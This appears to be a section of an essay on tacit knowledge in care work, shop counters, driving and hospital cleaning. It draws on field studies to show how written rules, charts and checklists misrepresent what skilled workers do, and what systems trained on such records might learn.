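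The schedule also affects which aides look good. Nurses gave jomo and her colleagues suspicious looks if they sat in the hallway talking with a resident or doing a resident's nails, and came by to ask why they hadn't finished cleaning someone yet. The same managers ended training sessions by telling aides to treat residents like their own parents. A supervisor who judges by finished tasks will tend to prefer a brisk aide to a patient one, even if she tells aides to be kind. jomo was organising against the management at the time, so her account is one side of a dispute, but it fits what Foner found.

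### Why the charts mislead

Lopez (2006), in *Culture Change Management in Long-Term Care*, found that aides at Heartland Community, a non-profit nursing home, could not finish their work on time without breaking important care rules. The home had above-average staffing and its managers wanted it to be a caring community, but public insurance paid too little for it to hire enough staff.

When a rule requires two aides to lift a heavy resident, one aide may still do it alone because everybody else is busy. She is unlikely to write that down. Her supervisor may know and say nothing, since enforcing the rule would leave work undone. The managers need the rule in case an inspector or a lawyer asks, and the resident may prefer a quick lift to a long wait. In a 1954 study of a gypsum plant, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner called this arrangement "mock bureaucracy". His example was a no-smoking rule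 that managers and workers both ignored until an inspector came.

Diamond's *Making Gray Gold*, an account of working in nursing homes, has a chapter named after a saying about records, "If It's Not Charted, It Didn't Happen". Aides' work won't count unless it is charted, though charting something doesn't prove that it happened. Staff also have to chart things that they can't know. Insurers wanted the home care nurses Stone interviewed to write down the date a wound would heal, which one nurse called "such a crapshoot". If a patient failed to progress towards the written goals, Medicare could stop paying, so staff had to decide whether to find some way of showing progress.

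Aides in Jomo's nursing home documented their repeated requests for repairs and safety equipment so that managers couldn't blame them after an accident, although nobody read the notes. The care plans had useful information, such as who needed a hearing aid and what level to set someone's oxygen to, and a new aide depended on them. But nobody kept the plans up to date, and experienced aides relied on what they could see and hear.

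Most of these errors make the charts match the official job description more closely, so they don't cancel out. Aides leave out kindnesses that the rules forbid, and when they break a rule, they have reason to chart the task as if they had followed it. A model trained on a million such charts instead of a thousand would therefore learn the official version of care more precisely but get no closer to the actual work. It would also learn that aides have enough time in a shift to follow every rule, which was false at Heartland.

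Records of outcomes are somewhat better. Rodriquez's *Labors of Love* (2014), based on eighteen months in two nursing homes, notes that regulators judge quality partly by how many residents develop bedsores, which come from lying or sitting too long in one position. A bedsore is harder to hide than a failure to turn a resident. Bedsore counts give some indication of whether staff move residents often enough, but not of whether they do it gently.

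### What the rules are for

Aides should not always do as they think best. In *Nursing home aides*, Foner (1994) found that a small minority of aides in the New York nursing home she studied were consistently cruel and another small minority were consistently warm and supportive. Most were kind and helpful most of the time, but she saw many instances of harsh treatment. Removing the cruel aides from a set of training recordings would therefore not remove all the harsh treatment, because some of it would come from aides who were usually kind.

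jomo is frank about how this happens. Tired aides who couldn't meet everyone's needs told themselves that it was the bosses' fault, which was often true, and some then used the same excuse for handling residents roughly when they didn't have to. "No bruises, no evidence" was one defence. Colleagues did object, in whispers and glances, because they had standards of their own. But an old woman with dementia can't rely on whispers.

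Rules protect the workers as well. The son of one Plusmore client wanted his mother's aide to wash the whole household's dishes and clean up after the dog. The supervisor repeatedly went through the care plan with him on the phone and told him that the aide was there only for his mother. The bans on ladders and heavy lifting are also partly meant to keep aides from getting hurt. Without a written job description, an aide would have had to argue these points alone in the client's home.

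Employers also get devoted care cheaply. Doris Robinson, a Belltower worker, drove about an hour each way to see a widower in his nineties who couldn't bear to eat alone, and paid for her own breakfast and drink when they went out together. Buch estimated that after these costs and petrol Doris made $5 or less for a four-hour shift, and she could keep visiting only because the client lent her money. The nursing home staff Rodriquez studied said they stayed, despite low pay and almost no prospects, because they loved the residents. A developer who treats the best recorded care as the normal standard may be treating unpaid work as part of the job.

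### What a stand-in could take over

Some of this care is knowledge that good notes could pass on. A replacement worker who had read everything the regular one knows would know to smell the milk and put ice in the tea. In jomo's home, a resident called Lara grew frightened of dying while she was being fed, and jomo calmed her by asking about her son Tobias, whom she never tired of describing. "Ask about Tobias" would fit on a care plan, and it takes no extra time because the aide can ask while feeding her.

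In *Rationalized aging*, Glaser (2019) recalls working as a paid companion to Nancy, an 84-year-old woman with dementia in a New York care home. The family hired her for conversation and walks, while a single nursing aide provided physical care for everyone on the floor, up to twenty people. For two weeks nobody told Glaser that Nancy was incontinent, until the aide complained, "You bring her back wet". Glaser concludes that nobody can separate an old person's physical needs from her need for company. The argument is persuasive about how the work is organised, but one sentence from Nancy's daughter would have prevented this particular failure.

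Other knowledge is a general skill that a good worker brings to every client. Plusmore kept some of its most reliable workers as stand-ins, who had to figure out quickly what a new client needed, often with hardly any information. They evidently did it well, because clients became attached to them within days and were dissatisfied with whoever came next.

That attachment is harder to transfer to someone else. When Maria hurt her leg on the ice, Mrs. Silverman had already stripped her bed for her son's visit and needed help putting the house in order. Every day Belltower offered a substitute, who could easily have changed the sheets, but Mrs. Silverman was reluctant to have one and kept asking when Maria would be back.

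Clients help build their relationships with care workers. For *The use of home care as relational work*, Harnett, Möllergren and Jönson (2024) interviewed 34 home care users in Sweden and observed 15 care visits. The clients tried to make visits pleasant for the staff and took an interest in them as individuals. A recording that covers only the worker's actions would miss these efforts, and they don't carry over to a new worker.

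A relationship also changes what the same act means. After Sally retired, her replacement, Luisa, asked Ms. Murphy why she took her medication and when she had got arthritis. Ms. Murphy, a former nurse, thought Luisa took her for an imbecile. She later found out that the agency had told Luisa to ask, and after some weeks the two got on better. Sally had left her alone at the dining table for most of each visit, which might have looked cold to an observer, but Ms. Murphy had grown up without fuss and liked it that way. Luisa could have learned from notes to fuss less, but they couldn't have given her Sally's standing with Ms. Murphy, who might have taken the same questions differently from Sally.

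It can be hard to tell from the outside, though, whether there is a relationship. Nancy's daughter told Glaser to hide that she was paid and to behave like an ordinary visitor. A film of their lunches would have shown a younger woman cutting up a sandwich for an older one and asking about her years abroad, as a friend might have done. Whether it matters that Glaser was paid depends on what Nancy would have wanted to know, and nobody asked her. The same question will come up with care robots that keep people company.

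Stone heard about a patient with a crippling disease who had received home care for ten years. Staff feared that Medicare would soon stop paying for it. His aide told him, "if they cut you off, you won't go without a bath", and said that she would come after work. A colleague who read about this in the notes would know what the aide had promised but would not be bound by it. The colleague or the agency could make a new promise, and the agency's might be safer in one respect, because a single aide can fall ill or retire. But the agency could promise only the bath, while the aide had also offered to come herself.

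## Field studies of shop and counter work

A shop clerk often has less than a minute with each customer, while a home care worker may have years to learn what a client likes. Employers have tried to standardise clerks' short exchanges with customers by telling clerks what to say and how friendly to be.

### Friendliness and queues

Sutton and Rafaeli (1988), in *Untangling the Relationship between Displayed Emotions and Organizational Sales*, tested the common belief that friendly clerks sell more. They used data on 576 convenience stores, where head office had used a checklist to score clerks on whether they greeted customers, smiled, made eye contact and said thank you. Sutton and Rafaeli expected the friendlier stores to have higher sales, but on the whole those stores sold less.

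Sutton and Rafaeli then did fieldwork to find out why clerks smiled less in stores with higher sales, and concluded that high sales were mainly a sign of a busy store. Where queues were long, clerks and customers were short of time and the accepted manner was neutral. In quiet stores, clerks were expected to be friendly. A reanalysis of the original figures confirmed that clerks in fast-paced stores with long queues were less likely to show good cheer. Crowds had both raised sales and discouraged smiling, so the pattern was not a result of smiling driving customers away.

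Suppose a clerk spends an extra fifteen seconds on a greeting and a remark about the weather. In an empty shop this holds nobody up, and the customer may enjoy it. With eight people waiting, it adds two minutes to their combined wait. A clerk who nods, takes the money and turns to the next person is being considerate to the whole queue, but she loses marks on the checklist. The checklist described good service at a quiet counter reasonably well, but head office applied it to every counter.

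A developer could misuse these data in two opposite ways. An AI system trained to score well on the checklist would chat while the queue grew. One trained on the sales figures might learn that smiling loses money, although unfriendly service would not bring more customers into a quiet store. Recordings of good clerks would be more useful, but only if they showed the queue. Otherwise, they would show no reason why the service was sometimes warm and sometimes curt.

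Now that somebody has noticed that the queue matters, head office could add a rule to the checklist, such as telling clerks to skip the small talk when more than three people are waiting. That would fix most cases, but it would still be wrong for a customer who reaches the front of a long queue in tears.

Some of the neutral faces may have been due to tiredness rather than judgment, and a comparison of stores can't separate the two. Later research suggests that pressure matters. In an interview with Social Science Space, one of the researchers said that staff satisfaction predicted responsive service less well in stores with high sales. Her team thought this was because satisfied employees have less opportunity to show their satisfaction in a busy store.

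### Scripts at the fast-food counter

Fast-food companies have written much more detailed instructions. The sociologist Robin Leidner studied McDonald's for *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993). According to Dollars & Sense's *Scripted Talk*, she found that the company had decided in advance how to do almost every task. Counter workers followed six steps, from greeting the customer to thanking them and asking for repeat business. They had to say "May I help you, ma'am" and not "Can I help someone?", although the second is useful when several people are at the counter and nobody knows who is next.

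According to the publisher's synopsis on the website of the bookseller Blackwell's, Leidner found that some workers resented the scripts, but others liked them because they simplified the job and gave some psychological protection against unpleasant customers. A worker who is only saying her lines has less reason to take a rude reply personally. Scripts also suit customers who want something ordinary, since they know what will happen next and even a new employee can serve them quickly.

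Other scripts work against the customer's interests. Leidner also studied Combined Insurance, which taught its agents ways to overcome customers' resistance. A customer who didn't need insurance would have been better off if the agent hadn't followed the script.

Even simple scripts don't fully determine what people say. Chan and Chandra Sagaran (2019) analysed audio recordings from a fast-food counter and found that the talk varied with how workers and customers understood their roles. A developer who had only the script would miss this variation.

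### Looking bored on purpose

Christine Williams, a sociologist at the University of Texas, worked for three months as a clerk in two large American toy shops. *Shopping as Symbolic Interaction* (Williams, 2006) contrasts the companies' official rules with "the ropes", the informal rules that clerks learned from one another.

At the shop Williams calls the Toy Warehouse, managers wanted staff to show enthusiasm and concern, but the Black women at the service desk looked bored, suspicious or slightly annoyed when customers returned goods. Williams came to see this as a technique. Many white customers assumed that these women were incompetent, and a clerk who was cheerful and then couldn't solve the problem seemed to prove them right. If she made the problem look insurmountable and then solved it, as she usually did, she earned a little respect. The shop received poor customer service evaluations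 because of the clerks' manner.

Williams learned to keep her face blank and gaze into the distance when she had to wait for a manager at the till, because customers became impatient if she looked impatient. At the service desk she bowed her head slightly, raised her eyebrows and neither smiled nor frowned. Once she had done the job, she could put all this into words precisely. Management hadn't written it down because it wanted clerks to do the opposite. The same expressions would not necessarily work for another clerk, because customers judged Williams, a white woman, differently from her Black colleagues.

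Some good service also looked like bad service. A white customer stopped Williams's colleague Gail, who was hurrying across the floor, and asked for a gift idea for a ten-year-old boy. Gail practically shouted that she had girls, not sons, and kept walking. The customer looked startled. Gail then found a colleague with sons to answer the question, but the customer didn't know that. An observer with a friendliness checklist would have failed Gail, but might have passed her after watching for another minute.

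### What customers valued

At the other shop, Diamond Toys, managers told clerks to approach every customer within thirty seconds and sell at least two items per transaction. Clerks received a printout of their results three times a shift. Customers wanted help choosing a present and would wait patiently for it. They asked which toy would suit two sisters aged five and nine, or how "Baby Mozart" compared with "Baby Bach".

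The clerks earned about $7.50 an hour and had no training in the merchandise. Williams had no children and knew almost nothing about toys. She writes that she and her colleagues "literally made up" their advice. The customers seemed satisfied and the shop made its sales, so neither customer ratings nor sales figures would have shown that the advice was invented. An AI system trained on either could learn to give confident advice about toys without any basis for it.

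Employers can also overestimate how much friendliness customers want. In an experiment described by Queen's University's Smith School of Business, people were less willing to stay in a store with a very friendly salesperson than with one who was merely polite. The marketing researcher Laurence Ashworth thinks excessive friendliness makes people uncomfortable because it treats a stranger as an old friend. In a telephone survey of 1,000 shoppers reported by Knowledge at Wharton, 33% had been unable to find a salesperson on their last shopping trip, and 25% reported that staff ignored them, without a greeting, a smile or eye contact. The Wharton analysts estimated that retailers lost 6% of their customers because of missing staff and 3% because staff ignored them. A checklist that covers only greetings and smiles would miss the larger problem.

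For some customers, though, the conversation may be part of the reason for going to the shop. The sociologist Allison Pugh argues in an interview with UVA Today that self-checkout and similar conveniences deprive people of valuable social contact. An experiment published in 2014 gives this some support. The psychologists Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn asked some coffee-shop customers to smile and chat briefly with the barista, and others to be as efficient as possible. Those who chatted left in a better mood and with a stronger sense of belonging. But these were ordinary customers following an instruction, and it is less clear how much a chat at the till helps someone who sees nobody else all week.

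The Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo has opened "chat checkouts" for customers who are not in a hurry. This neatly solves the problem of the crowded counter, because customers choose the slow lane themselves and the cashier doesn't have to guess who wants to talk. It won't help a lonely customer who is too embarrassed to join that queue.

### Beside the self-checkout

Self-checkout separates scanning from the rest of a cashier's job. For *Pseudo-Automation* (2025), Moradi, Levy and Cheyre interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in the United States who had worked with these machines. They call the technology pseudo-automation because scanning still takes human labour, which customers now provide unpaid.

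At a staffed till, much of the work follows a procedure. One store manager cited the training mnemonics BOB and LISA, for "bottom of the basket" and "look inside for all items". These are good rules that a cashier can follow every time. At self-checkout, one employee often watched four or more machines, and nearly every conversation started with something going wrong. In *AI in Context*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Mateescu and Elish (2019) likewise found that grocery workers had to help confused customers use the machines.

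Cashiers also had to deal with angry customers. One said that people blamed the machine for wasting their time, and he tried to calm them down while he fixed the problem. Another, while helping a customer who had rung up organic lemons instead of regular ones, noticed two unscanned items in the bag. She asked, "did you want to pay for the two items you put in your bag?" The question let the customer treat the missed scans as an oversight, but the customer swore at her.

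Moradi and colleagues call another technique *scapegoating*. Cashiers often blamed the machine when it flagged a possible theft. At a health-food store, staff who saw someone leaving without paying would run after them and say that their card hadn't gone through. The manager said he didn't know whether these customers had forgotten or were stealing. Either way, the excuse let them come back and pay without being accused.

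This is tactful, but it involves telling customers things that may be false. It works because everyone knows that the machines make mistakes. Moradi and colleagues point out that a more accurate machine could make these encounters more hostile, because cashiers would no longer have a plausible excuse to offer. An engineer who counted only false alarms would see the improvement in accuracy and miss this effect.

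Cashiers also used friendliness to prevent theft. When they suspected a shopper of stealing, they asked how they could help and what the person was planning to build with all those tools. One cashier called it "customer servicing them to death". Some shoppers abandoned carts of expensive goods and left. These exchanges would score as excellent service on a friendliness checklist, although the cashiers meant them to deter theft.

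Moradi and colleagues relied on cashiers' accounts of their own conduct and didn't interview customers. They found ten of the 22 cashiers through a workers' rights group and an online forum called "retailhell", where people might be expected to dislike self-checkout. The other twelve, recruited through a Facebook advertisement, said much the same. Management may not have heard any of this. Retail workers who spoke to researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, described many flaws in self-checkout but didn't believe they had any say in fixing them.

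### Whom shop workers suspect

Cashiers who try to prevent theft have to guess who might be stealing, and shop workers' guesses can be racially biased. In Schreer, Smith and Thomas's *'Shopping While Black'* (2009), Black and white testers in high-end stores asked a salesperson to remove the security sensor from a pair of sunglasses so they could try them on. The staff always agreed, but they stared at and followed the Black testers more, which a record of only the requests and responses would not show.

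Pacific Standard's *More Evidence That Black Shoppers Are Subject to Racism* describes a survey of 55 Black residents of the New York area. Fifty-nine percent remembered staff watching them as potential shoplifters, and 52% said a salesperson had assumed they were too poor to buy something.

Prejudice also affects who gets an exception to the rules. A manager at the Toy Warehouse told staff to give customers the benefit of the doubt over returns, since a family might spend $20,000 on toys for each child. In Williams's experience, only white women got this treatment. When a till fault left a Black customer waiting over an hour for a pair of skates, Williams suggested letting the customer take them and go, but her colleagues found the idea hilarious.

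Furth-Matzkin (2022) measured this kind of leniency in *Discriminatory Enforcement of Consumer Contracts*. She sent 19 trained testers, similar in age and dress, to 59 Chicago stores to return unworn clothes without a receipt. Every store's written policy required one. The staff offered an immediate refund to 9% of the white testers and 2% of the Black testers. When store credit and exchanges are included, 74% of white testers and 59% of Black testers got something. The gap grew when refused testers asked for a manager, so referring the decision upwards did not correct the bias. The published version, *Racial Discrimination in Retailers' Willingness to Accept Returns* (Furth-Matzkin, 2025), adds that white women did best, as they had at the Toy Warehouse.

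*Behavioral biases in the service encounter*, an observational study of 309 encounters in shops and other service businesses, complicates this picture. Staff were generally less likely to smile, thank the customer or make eye contact if the customer was white, male, young or casually dressed. But a count of smiles is a poor test for prejudice, because courtesy is different from trust. Extra attention can even be a sign of suspicion, as it was from the cashiers who were friendliest to suspected thieves.

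Written rules can be fairer than the tacit judgment of the people who apply them. Furth-Matzkin cites a study of an Atlanta department store whose security guards had instructions to choose shoppers for surveillance at random. When the guards could depart from these instructions, they chose a disproportionate number of non-white shoppers. A system trained on their choices would learn to predict whom the guards suspected rather than who was stealing.

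The choice is harder for returns. Strictly enforcing the receipt policy in the Chicago stores would have treated everyone equally, but it would also have turned away the majority of customers in both groups, who now get some help. A system that copied the clerks would preserve both the help and the discrimination. A developer couldn't remove the discrimination by checking recordings one at a time for broken rules, because the clerks who refused a return were following the written policy. Furth-Matzkin could detect it only by sending similar customers with the same request and comparing the answers.

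## Field studies of driving

Drivers deal with strangers all the time, mostly without speaking. Their formal task description is unusually full. The highway code covers who gives way to whom, and a bus driver also has a route, a timetable and a table of fares. But all drivers still need judgment to fit in with the other people on the road, and those who drive for a living also need it to deal with passengers and their own tiredness.

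### Offers made by moving

Barry Brown, Eric Laurier and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed video of road users in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States for *Designing Motion* (2023). They describe five elements of movement that people use to coordinate in traffic: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine these elements to make and accept offers, make requests, and show urgency or a preference, as Brown explains in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024).

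Suppose a driver wants to join a slow line of traffic from a side street. She asks to be let in by indicating and edging forward until her front wheels are just past the kerb. A driver in the line offers her a gap by holding back slightly, and she accepts by moving into it at once. If she hesitates, he will probably take this as a refusal and close the gap. A driver can also show a pedestrian that it is safe to step out by slowing down well before a crossing. If the driver brakes late, the pedestrian is left unsure, even if the car stops at the same line.

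Stopping is the most ambiguous of the five, because a stationary driver may be giving way, looking for an address or letting someone out. Hannah Pelikan, who films encounters between people and self-driving shuttle buses, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* that human interaction has no "time-out mode". Other road users interpret a stop even if the driver meant nothing by it, which is one reason self-driving cars cause confusion when they halt because they are uncertain.

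Road users have little except one another's movements to go on, and a camera can record most of these, so traffic is a promising case for learning from demonstrations. But the recorded movements still have to be interpreted. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin (2016), in *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a woman in California who takes a large step into the road from behind a parked car. Software that treats her as a moving object will predict a possible collision. A human driver sees that she is walking round her own car to get in on the driver's side. In another of their examples, two women step off the kerb, and then one slows down and points. The driver waiting for them sees that they are together and still deciding where to go, and drives on. To interpret these scenes correctly, a system has to know how people get into cars and how companions behave, as well as how traffic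 moves.

### A pushchair at a stop sign

For *Three Player Interactions in Urban Settings*, Nathanael and Papakostopoulos (2023) filmed a junction of two narrow one-way streets in Athens for 986 minutes. Drivers on one street had a stop sign and had to give way to drivers on the other. The researchers found 153 episodes in which a driver at the stop sign went ahead of a nearby vehicle that had priority. The driver forced the other vehicle to yield in only 27 of these. In the other 126, the vehicle with priority had already yielded to a third road user, and the driver at the stop sign used the gap.

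In one of these episodes, a group of pedestrians with a pushchair started to cross the main street where there was no marked crossing. A car on the main street came to a full stop for them. The driver at the stop sign could see why the car had stopped and tell that it would stay there while the group was in front of it. The driver crossed before the car moved.

The stop sign gives priority to the car on the main street, so on a strict reading the second driver should have waited for it to go. But that car could not go, and its driver lost nothing if someone else used the junction in the meantime. The rule sets the order of the two cars but does not cover the case where the first driver has given up a turn to pedestrians. The second driver had to judge whether there was room to use the turn offered to the pedestrians as well.

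An amendment allowing drivers to go when the other car is blocked would not settle the matter either, because the acceptability of the move depends on timing. Let *t*<sub>b</sub> be the moment when the pedestrians stop blocking the first car, and let the second car enter the junction at *t*<sub>1</sub> and leave it at *t*<sub>2</sub>. Nathanael and Papakostopoulos distinguish three levels:

- *Cautious*: the second car has left before the block ends (*t*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>b</sub>), so the first driver loses no time.
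- *Marginal*: the second car enters before the block ends and leaves after it (*t*<sub>1</sub> < *t*<sub>b</sub> < *t*<sub>2</sub>), which costs the first driver up to *t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>b</sub>.
- *Abusive*: the second car enters only after the block has ended (*t*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *t*<sub>b</sub>), so the first driver has to wait for the whole manoeuvre.

The second driver has to decide before knowing *t*<sub>b</sub> or *t*<sub>2</sub>, by estimating how fast people with a pushchair will walk and how quickly the car will pull away. Mistakes at this junction usually have minor consequences. Even the types of move that the researchers considered abusive delayed the other driver by only about two to three seconds.

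Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin saw drivers do something similar at American four-way stops, where cars should cross in the order they arrive. A driver who arrived later would go first if another car was blocking the driver whose turn it was. They called this piggybacking and found that other road users accepted it. Engineers at Nissan, which the two were advising, were keen to program it because their vehicle already tracked the queue. Once somebody had noticed the practice, much of it could be written as a rule. But the Athens researchers also use "piggybacking" for one of their types and class it as abusive, so a programmer would still have to decide when it was rude.

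Some driving conventions are local. In Pittsburgh, a driver turning left often goes first when the light turns green, if the oncoming driver is willing. The "Pittsburgh left" is illegal, but it speeds up traffic because the turning car doesn't hold up everyone behind it. This is collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. A system that learned the habit from recordings of Pittsburgh traffic could cause a crash in a city where oncoming drivers don't expect it.

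The figure of 126 episodes probably overstates how considerate the Athens drivers were. Nathanael and Papakostopoulos couldn't see anyone's motives, so whenever a third person visibly held up the car with priority, they treated the delay as the main reason for the crossing. Some of those drivers might have ignored the stop sign anyway.

### Passengers

Flora Cooknell, an anthropologist, rode with the drivers of a community transport charity in southern England and described their work for CUSAS, the Cambridge University Social Anthropology Society. The charity's minibuses carry older, disabled and isolated people to the shops, the doctor or a lunch club. One driver, Bert, told her, "I'm a driver: I don't help people that much." Cooknell had just watched him stop outside a passenger's bungalow, 100 metres past the bus stop, and get out to help the woman aboard with her bags.

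Drivers carried shopping up to third-floor flats and rang relatives when a passenger couldn't find her keys. One spent ten minutes helping a nervous, frail woman down on the wheelchair lift. Cooknell also heard of drivers who had discovered that a passenger was gravely ill or dead by following up when the person didn't appear for a ride. Another driver, Len, arrived five minutes early at the house of a man called Brian and asked whether he had been to boules that week. Len regarded dropping out of such activities as a sign of declining health, so the question was more than the small talk it sounded like. He asked his father-in-law, who belonged to the same club, to tell him whether Brian went the following week.

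A camera facing the road would have recorded almost none of this, only a minibus standing still outside a house. The vehicle's log would have shown that Len was early. Even a microphone in the cab would have recorded only a question about boules.

Good judgment also meant sometimes not helping. Ethel, who used a wheelchair and missed the independence of having a car, insisted on fastening the wheelchair straps herself. Some men refused help with their shopping even when struggling. Bert extended this respect for independence to seat belts. Although the law required them, he made only small children wear them, while other drivers fastened them for passengers who seemed particularly frail. Bert's approach would have been a poor one for a machine to copy, even if his passengers may have liked it.

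Drivers on ordinary buses make some of the same judgments. For *Designing the Future of Transit Work* (2022), Fox, Martelaro and colleagues held eight focus groups with American bus operators, who said they had to judge quickly whether to step into a conflict, help a passenger themselves or call for support. Several said nobody had taught them how to deal with passengers. The project's partners included transport unions, and operators worried about automation have reason to stress what machines can't do. But a transit employee named Singh gave a similar account of training to METRO Magazine, a trade publication. He said his agency taught the technical side of the job well, while new operators learned how to handle passengers from mentors who rode along with them.

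When operators do put this knowledge into words, the result can be too general. An operator in Seattle's King County, a former security officer, said in Streetsblog USA's *What It's Like to Be a Woman Transit Operator* (2023) that mentally ill passengers respond well if the driver turns round and makes eye contact. That may well be true of most of them, but someone who is frightened or paranoid could take it as a threat. She wanted role-play training, which would let operators practise on different cases.

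Bus drivers also have to decide when to deviate from the timetable. If a driver with 30 people aboard waits 15 seconds for someone running to the stop, the passengers lose seven and a half minutes between them. That is hard to justify if another bus is two minutes behind, but if the next one comes in an hour, the runner gains far more than the others lose, unless one of them misses a train. Bert once waited at a railway station so that a regular passenger's eight-year-old grandson, who was on board, could watch a train go by. The wait would count against him in a punctuality score, although the boy was delighted and people praised Bert when a video of it appeared on Facebook.

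Drivers also use discretion when they let someone ride without paying, and they do not extend it equally. Redzo Mujcic and Paul Frijters sent testers of different ethnic backgrounds onto buses in Queensland, Australia, with empty travel cards to ask for a free ride. Drivers agreed for 72% of the white testers and 36% of the Black testers, and agreed more often when testers wore business clothes or army uniforms. Like the shop clerks who bent the returns policy, the drivers who agreed broke a rule to be kind, so the drivers who treated testers unequally were still following the rule each time they refused.

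### Hours and tiredness

Truckers work mostly alone, and they have to judge their own condition as well as other people's. American rules generally allow them to drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period, after at least 10 hours off duty. Karen Levy, a sociologist who also worked on the self-checkout study, talked to truckers at truck stops and trade shows for *Data Driven* (2022). Truckers told her that their own judgment was a better guide than a clock to when they were fit to drive.

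The legal limits on truckers' hours are a poor guide to how tired they are. A trucker who has spent ten hours off duty beside a noisy refrigerated trailer may have hardly slept, but he can legally drive all day. Another may feel wide awake half an hour from home but have to stop because he has run out of hours. The 14-hour clock usually keeps running during a short nap, so the rule can discourage rest when a driver needs it most. *The Contexts of Control* (Levy, 2015) describes how firms use tracking data to challenge what drivers report about the road and their own bodies. If a driver says he is too tired to go on, a dispatcher hundreds of miles away can reply that he still has three hours left.

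People are not very good at judging their own tiredness. In a 2003 experiment, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited healthy adults to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. Their attention got steadily worse, but after the first few days they reported feeling only slightly sleepier. A trucker who has been short of sleep for weeks may therefore believe he is fine. Firms commonly pay by the mile, which gives him another reason to believe it. The written limit on driving hours protects him from his own judgment and from his employer. Electronic logs make the limit harder to evade but have not clearly reduced crashes.

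A truck driver has to decide where to stop, often hours ahead, because truck stops fill up in the evening. He gives up paid miles if he stops early, but if he drives on he may run out of legal hours with nowhere to park except the hard shoulder or an unlit lot. In 2009 a trucker called Jason Rivenburg arrived too early for a delivery in South Carolina and parked at an abandoned petrol station, where a robber shot him dead. Congress later passed a law named after him to address the shortage of truck parking.

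A recording of the road would show when a tired driver drifted across a lane, but not why a careful one stopped at four in the afternoon with hours to spare. He stopped because he had slept badly and had guessed which truck stops would be full by six.

### Whom a taxi driver picks up

Taxi drivers make a similar safety judgment about other people, often in the few seconds it takes to approach someone at the kerb. For *Streetwise* (2005), Gambetta and Hamill interviewed 45 taxi drivers and dispatchers in Belfast and 63 drivers in New York. They also spoke to passengers, including some who looked threatening and some who had run off without paying. According to a 1996 federal report they cite, American taxi drivers were sixty times as likely as the average worker to be murdered at work. In Belfast, attackers had killed seventeen drivers, most of them Catholic, since 1972.

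Gambetta and Hamill describe the driver's choice as a game. In their illustration, the driver gains 3 by picking up a good passenger, loses 3 by picking up a bad one, and gets 0 by refusing. More generally, let *g* be the gain from a good passenger, *l* the loss from a bad one and *p* the chance that this passenger is bad. On average, stopping pays if

$$p < \frac{g}{g + l}$$

With their numbers, the driver should stop for anyone who is more likely to be good than bad. But if a fare is worth $10 and a robbery costs $1,000, he should refuse anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being a robber. A driver can therefore reasonably refuse someone who is almost certainly harmless.

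Drivers often attributed their choices to "gut feelings" or a "sixth sense". Gambetta and Hamill expected to find reasoning behind these feelings. According to their theory, a sign is reliable if it is easy for an honest passenger to show but too hard for a robber to fake. Anyone can smile or wear a cross, so drivers should discount both. A familiar face is much harder to fake, and so is walking out of a respectable restaurant. If no single sign is reliable enough, drivers should look for several that agree.

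In a summary of the book, the blogger peixian lists drivers' preferences for calm passengers over agitated ones, people who phoned over people who hailed from the street, women over men, white passengers over Black ones, and wealthier passengers over poorer ones. Bowman, reviewing the book in *Entry Points*, notes that race was only one of several visual cues in New York, and not the most important. Race still counted against people who had done nothing wrong. Lawrence Otis Graham, a Black writer, waved a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* to get taxis to stop.

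Skill and prejudice are hard to separate here because drivers may use both in the same glance. A driver who passes a young Black man late at night may have noticed that he was standing away from the street lights and kept looking over his shoulder. The driver may also have reacted to his skin color, and may not know which of these led to the decision. Some uses of group identity have more basis than others. A Catholic driver in Belfast had reason to fear a sectarian attack, but Gambetta and Hamill also mention a widespread belief there that Catholics' eyes are closer together, which is false.

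Experience corrects a driver's misplaced trust more reliably than his misplaced distrust. A driver who wrongly trusts people in suits will eventually pick up a robber in a suit, but one who wrongly distrusts a group never picks up its members, so he doesn't find out that they would have paid and gone home. If his colleagues share the belief, they can't correct him either. A firm's trip records have the same gap, because they contain outcomes only for the passengers drivers accepted.

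These interviews are better evidence of which cues drivers use than of how well the cues work. Gambetta and Hamill acknowledge that their fieldwork couldn't properly test their theory. In New York, language problems and suspicion made some interviews unusable. They considered showing drivers photographs of possible passengers but decided against it, partly because drivers would have asked where and when they were seeing this person, and whether there was a football match in town.

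Recordings of the road would capture some of the information drivers use, such as the place and the hour. They would omit the dispatcher's warning, what other drivers had said about last week's robbery, and often the brief exchange through the window that changed the driver's mind. But they would show the skin colour and clothes of everyone the driver passed. A system trained on them to predict whom drivers stop for would have to rely more on appearance than the drivers did, so it could reproduce the drivers' prejudice without much of their skill.

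## What happened when workers were held to the written description

Field studies can show that workers make unwritten judgments, but not how much worse the work would go without them. Natural experiments, in which researchers compare results with and without a real change in rules or contracts, are more useful for that. For example, hospitals have contracted out their cleaning, governments have timed truckers and care workers electronically, and unions have told their members to do exactly what the rule book says. Pay or staffing often changed at the same time, which makes the effect of the new rules or contracts harder to isolate.

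### Contracts and checklists in hospital cleaning

When an English hospital contracts out its cleaning, a company agrees to provide a specified service for a fixed price. Economists expect the company to save money on whatever the contract leaves vague. Elkomy, Cookson and Jones (2019) tested this in *Cheap and Dirty* by following hospital trusts, the bodies that run England's public hospitals, over several years. They measured patients' health by the rate of infection with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Contracted-out cleaning cost less but was of lower quality, and more patients caught MRSA. They controlled for lasting differences between trusts and for changes that affected every trust in a given year, so neither old buildings nor a national hygiene campaign should explain the result.

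Veronica Toffolutti and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2017, using data on 126 trusts from 2010 to 2014. Trusts with outside cleaners had about 2.3 MRSA cases per 100,000 bed-days, against about 1.5 in trusts that employed their own. In a full 1,000-bed hospital, that would mean about eight cases a year instead of five.

Contracting out could plausibly damage cleaners' judgment, because a cleaner who works for an outside company and moves between wards has less chance to learn when a corridor is quiet or which nurse to warn about a spill. But Toffolutti's team also found that trusts with outside cleaners had fewer cleaning staff per bed, which could raise infections even if cleaners' judgment had not declined. Staff in these trusts also rated their hand-washing facilities worse, and MRSA spreads largely on hands.

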